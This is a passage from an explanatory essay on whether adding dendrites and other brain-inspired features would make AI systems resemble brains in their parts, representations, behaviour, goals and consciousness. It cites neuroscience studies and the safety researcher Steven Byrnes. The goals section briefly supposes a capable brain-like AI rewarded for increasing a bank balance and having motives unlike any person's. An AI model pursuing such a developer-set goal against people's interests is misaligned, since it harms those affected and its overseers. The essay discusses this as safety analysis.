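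Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's report, told Patel in an interview the following month that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's reward functions. These are the many specific signals, shaped by evolution, that guide what a young brain learns and when. If he is right, AI lacks information rather than computing power, and existing chips and point neurons would be good enough. The delay would depend on how long it takes to work out these signals or find substitutes, and a discovery could shorten it suddenly.

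Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, spent decades looking for the brain's version of it and came to suspect that the artificial version is better. He argued in 2023 that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. Backpropagation may therefore store more knowledge in each connection.

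The argument compares how much the two systems know, not how quickly they learned it. A person has far more synapses than a language model has connections, but lives for only about two or three billion seconds and sees vastly less text. A learning method that suits one of these situations may be wasteful in the other. So Hinton could be right about knowledge per connection and Sutskever could be right about learning from few examples.

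Hinton's view suggests earlier AI timelines than Sutskever's. An AI system with a better learning algorithm than the brain's could be built before computers can imitate dendrites. Many copies of it could also learn from different data and then share their weights, which people can't do, however capable their neurons are.

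## How similar brain-inspired AI would be to brains and minds

An AI system whose copies can pool what they learn would differ from any person, even if its units had dendrites. Two systems can also be alike in their parts, internal representations (the patterns of activity that different inputs produce), behaviour or goals, but similarity in one of these does not guarantee similarity in another. For example, a calculator and an accountant get the same sums from completely different parts, and two people with the same kinds of neurons may have opposite goals.

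### Parts

Adding dendrites makes a network's parts more like a brain's, but often only slightly. Chavlis and Poirazi's networks have branches but no spikes, and they learn by backpropagation. Hu and colleagues point out that most artificial networks keep the same wiring throughout training, whereas dendritic spines appear and disappear in the adult brain.

They see a closer parallel to dendrites in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a recent design in which each connection passes its input through a curve that training can reshape, instead of multiplying it by a weight. The parallel is loose because each curve acts on a single input, while a dendritic branch responds to the combination of inputs active on it.

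A feature copied from the brain can also lose its original purpose. Wu and colleagues note that dendrites give a cell a large surface for synapses within the limited space of the brain. Simulated neurons don't have this space constraint.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels at which one could copy a brain: the task it solves, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. Dendrites belong to the implementation, so copying them makes a system more brain-like at the other levels only if the system also uses a brain-like algorithm.

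### How researchers compare representations

Researchers compare representations by showing the same images to a network and to an animal or person and recording the activity of both. They mainly use two methods to compare the recordings.

The first, linear predictivity, uses the network's activity to predict the brain's. If z is the list of activities that an image produces in one layer of the network, the predicted brain responses are

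ŷ = Wz + b

The researchers fit the weights W and constants b on some of the images and test the predictions on others. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, usually divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. If noise limits the correlation to 0.6, a raw correlation of 0.48 becomes a score of 0.8.

The second method, representational similarity analysis, measures how differently the network responds to each pair of images and does the same for the brain. The score is the correlation between the two sets of differences.

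The methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the images are a red cat, a blue cat, a red car and a blue car. In the network, one unit has an activity of 10 for cats and 0 for cars, and another has 1 for red and 0 for blue. In the brain, one neuron has an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for cars, and another has 10 for red and 0 for blue. Each row of the table covers two pairs of images.

| Pair of images | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
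|---|---|---|
| Same object, different colour | 1 | 10 |
| Different object, same colour | 10 | 1 |
| Different object and colour | 10.05 | 10.05 |

Multiplying the first unit's activity by 0.1 and the second's by 10 reproduces the brain's responses exactly, so linear predictivity is perfect, but the correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.49. The network and the brain contain the same information, but colour dominates in one and the type of object in the other. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that similarity measures often conflict in practice too.

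### How well networks without dendrites match the cortex

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The models were convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, none of which had dendrites. With a linear readout and all the available data, the scores were 0.80 for electrode recordings from monkeys, 0.69 and 0.46 for two sets of human brain scans, and 0.25 to 0.45 for human recordings from outside the skull.

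The low scores do not necessarily mean that the networks are unlike brains. Fitting the readout on more brain responses raised the scores steadily, and for four of the datasets, extrapolating the fitted curves led towards a perfect score. The extrapolation is long, but it suggests that a shortage of recordings limits some of the scores. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) finds a related problem with two other measures, which underestimate similarity when researchers record only a few neurons.

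More training on images also improved the match, but with diminishing returns, and different designs reached similar levels. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex, scored high after very little training, while vision transformers scored lower. The gap narrowed with more training, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. If adding dendrites has an effect like that of CORnet-S's brain-inspired structure, it would improve the match most in networks with little training and make less difference in large, well-trained ones.

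Even training directly on brain data had only a small effect. When Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer both to classify images and to predict neural responses, its average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its classification accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

It is unclear whether vision models become better models of the brain as they improve. Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers matched the brain better, though the gains were smaller among the most accurate ones. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) tested 135 networks on neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and found that the match got worse as classification accuracy improved. The two findings could both be right, because the first study averaged over many brain areas and types of recording, while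 the second examined one part of the monkey brain in detail.

### Why a high score can mislead

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who had watched over a thousand short videos. By linear predictivity, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is a low standard because both people's recordings are noisy. Averaging the other nine people's scans sets a substantially higher one. On representational similarity, the best models did not do as well as another person's brain.

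Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. They used one person's activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to predict another person's activity in every visual region. The scores form a profile that is characteristic of V1 and very consistent across people. They made profiles for other regions in the same way, then checked whether the model layer matched to each region had the same profile as that region. In every model, the layers matched these profiles less closely than people matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly for most regions. A layer that predicts V1 and much later regions equally well probably doesn't work as V1 does, though it may still be useful for prediction.

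A network can predict neurons' activity well while its own units behave quite differently. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined a network trained to predict the spikes of real neurons. Most of its internal units lacked the typical time course of biological responses. Its accurate predictions came from a final layer that took a weighted sum of many of these units' outputs.

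Despite these problems, the measures can detect some effects of copying biology. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), very different architectures scored nearly the same in later visual areas, but in V1 the three best models were all VOneNets, which have known properties of V1 built in. Learning methods may matter too. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports that training a network layer by layer improved its match to V2, the next visual area.

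No published study seems to have tested whether dendritic units improve a network's match to brain recordings. Chavlis and Poirazi found that units in their dendritic networks tended to respond to several categories, as many cortical neurons do, but this general resemblance does not show how closely the units match recordings. In the closest study, *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a network feedback modelled on apical dendrites but left the comparison with neural data for future work.

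Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train matched networks with and without branches on the same images, then compare them with the same recordings at several stages of training. They could also compare the network's dendrites with real ones. In Xu's experiments, apical dendrites carried more information about the current rule, and somata carried more about the sound. Researchers could check whether a network with compartments shows the same division, but they couldn't do this with a point neuron because it has no separate compartments.

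### Errors and memories

Tugsbayar and colleagues do provide some evidence about behaviour. Their network had four visual and three auditory regions. Within each region, feedback from higher regions produced a factor

m = 1 + R(feedback)

where R sets negative values to zero. This factor multiplied the signal from ordinary input. If the input alone would give 2 and the feedback is 0.5, the result is 3. If the input gives 0, the result is 0 however strong the feedback is. The feedback can therefore amplify a response but not start one, which is roughly how apical input often works in the cortex.

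In the version modelled on human anatomy, visual regions sent ordinary input to auditory regions and received feedback from them. The researchers showed this network an ambiguous image with a sound that did not match it. The network tended to follow the image, and it showed the same preference for vision when its task was to identify sounds. People have a similar visual bias.

The bias depended on the wiring between brain areas as well as on dendrite-like feedback. A network with the same multiplication but with the connections between vision and hearing reversed did not share it. The feedback also did not make the network more capable overall. In a later version, where feedback could also drive cells weakly, a network without feedback between regions was about as accurate. The experiment used small networks and simple images and sounds, and its comparison with people was only qualitative.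 It suggests that dendrites could make behaviour more human-like when the wiring between brain areas is also human-like.

Testing whether a network makes the same mistakes as people requires comparing their individual answers, because a network and a person can be equally accurate but get different images wrong. Suppose each misclassifies 20 of 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 4 images. A much larger overlap would suggest that the same images are difficult for both. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes this kind of comparison, using people's choices for each image. Nobody appears to have used it to test whether dendrites make a network's errors more like people's.

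There is reason to doubt that dendritic computations would make AI much more similar to brains and minds. Mineault and colleagues discuss "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make, such as calling a cow on sand a camel. They attribute this error to training on labelled photographs, in which the background is a reliable clue. Animals, by contrast, evolved to pick out predators, prey and mates from the background. Training a dendritic network on the same photographs would still reward it for relying on the background.

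*Avoiding Catastrophe* argues that brains resist catastrophic forgetting far better than artificial networks, so a dendritic network that forgets less is more brain-like in that respect. But elastic weight consolidation also reduces forgetting, and it doesn't use dendrites. A network that forgets less also doesn't forget the way people do, because people gradually lose skills they don't use, while a network's weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

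A more specific test could use the way brains link memories. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, mice linked their memories of two enclosures when they had explored them five hours apart, but not a week apart. There is no reason to expect this effect in a dendritic network that receives a separate code for each task. The network might show it if its branches stayed easier to activate for a while after use, but a designer could give point neurons the same property.

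### Goals

Similar learning machinery can serve very different goals. Suppose two identical learners choose between keeping food and sharing it. Each updates its estimate V of an action's value by

V ← V + η(R − V)

where R is the reward and η is the learning rate. Both get a reward of 1 for keeping the food. The first also has an innate reward of 2 for seeing another animal eat, while the second gets nothing for sharing. With enough practice, the first learns to share and the second learns to keep everything. Adding dendrites to both might speed up their learning, but it would not change what they learn to want.

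Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies this idea to the whole brain, dividing it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, including the cortex and hippocampus, and starts life without useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and supplies the rewards that direct learning.

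1. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms. They learn different things partly because one brainstem rewards social status, for example, and the other rewards burying nuts.
2. A capable AI would need some innate drives, such as curiosity, at least early in training. It would not need the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. Byrnes's evidence is that some people with very unusual social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, are still generally intelligent.
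3. Developers would therefore have to copy the social instincts deliberately, and nobody yet knows exactly how these work. Developers can more easily add a reward of their own, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance.
4. A brain-like learning algorithm with such a reward could be highly capable and have motives unlike any person's.

A summary of Byrnes's revised series, *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, describes reward function design as critical for safety. Pyramidal neurons belong almost entirely to the learning subsystem, so on this view copying their dendrites would not determine an AI's basic motives.

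The argument assumes that the two subsystems are fairly separate and that the cortex has few motives of its own. Curiosity could be an exception if it comes partly from how the cortex is organized. Byrnes also accepts that sociopaths have some social instincts, so their case shows that intelligence can survive large changes in these drives, but not that it could develop without any. An AI might also acquire human-like habits by imitating human text or behaviour, although Byrnes would distinguish acting kindly as a means to an end from caring about others.

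Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful about copying the brain. They point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people can explore safely, cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. But they acknowledge that people also wage wars, hold biases and sometimes use great intelligence for harm. They therefore propose copying selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds, instead of a whole person.

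One of their proposals concerns the balance between goals. A designer who gives an AI several objectives usually adds them together with fixed weights:

L = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃

In practice, one term often dominates. A thirsty zebra has to weigh its need for water against the risk of crocodiles, and evolution has favoured animals that make such choices well. Mineault and colleagues suggest training AI through a sequence of tasks that resembles evolution, from basic movement and perception to more complex behaviour. They hope this would give AI a similar ability to balance goals and prevent alien errors.

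This hope depends on whether researchers can identify the mechanisms behind the useful traits, separate them from those behind the harmful ones, and move them into a system with a different body, training and rewards. Robust vision might transfer fairly well. Cooperation is harder, because understanding other people's thoughts makes it easier to deceive them as well as to help them. The roadmap itself warns that a copy can behave unexpectedly if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs.

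The two positions partly overlap. Mineault and colleagues also propose working out the brain's reward functions, which would be necessary for human-like motives if Byrnes is right. They consider simulating an entire brain in biophysical detail too, though they expect this to be many years away. Such a simulation would include both the dendrites and the steering subsystem, so an accurate one might well have human motives, good and bad. Neither position implies that adding dendrites to an otherwise ordinary AI would make its goals more human.

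### Consciousness

Some neuroscientists also connect apical dendrites with consciousness. Aru, Suzuki and Larkum proposed this idea in 2020, and *Dendritic Integration Theory* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2020) uses it to explain both whether someone is conscious and what they are conscious of. According to the theory, sensory signals near the soma contribute to conscious perception when contextual input to the apical dendrite amplifies them. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes supporting evidence from an experiment in which activating apical dendrites with light made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake animals, but not in anaesthetized ones. If the theory is right and this coupling is necessary for consciousness, present AI is not conscious, because it has no such coupling. It is less clear whether a network with simulated apical dendrites would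 be conscious, because that depends on whether consciousness requires the biological process itself or only the same pattern of computation. The main objection to the theory is that a mechanism can be necessary for consciousness in mammals without being enough to produce it, and anaesthesia changes much else in the brain. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* develops this objection with a thought experiment in which neurons keep firing as before after someone has disconnected and scattered them. Theories that identify consciousness with a detailed neural mechanism imply that the scattered neurons are conscious, unless they add further assumptions. Dendritic integration theory seems to face this problem too, since the coupling happens inside each cell.

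### Whether brain-inspired systems would resemble one another

The term "brain-inspired" covers many kinds of AI system. One might copy dendritic gating, another the brain's reward signals and a third its division into areas. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), an essay by an independent researcher, argues for copying the division into areas. It compares the transformer to the hippocampus and proposes combining transformers with differently built modules for vision, hearing, working memory and the control of action.

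Different structures can lead to different solutions. In one of Tugsbayar and colleagues' networks with randomly directed connections, a region meant for vision came to process sound, and the network still performed well. But Gokce and colleagues found that very different vision models matched the brain about equally well after enough training on images. Höfling and colleagues cite Conwell and colleagues (2024), who found that the variety of images a model was trained on was the most consistent influence on its match to the brain, across very different architectures.

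Training two systems on similar data may therefore make their representations more alike than giving them both dendrites. But equal scores don't prove that two systems work the same way, since Höfling and colleagues' stricter test separated models that had looked equivalent. The systems' goals could differ even more. Two AI systems with identical dendrites could have completely different aims if one were rewarded for raising a bank balance and the other for helping people.
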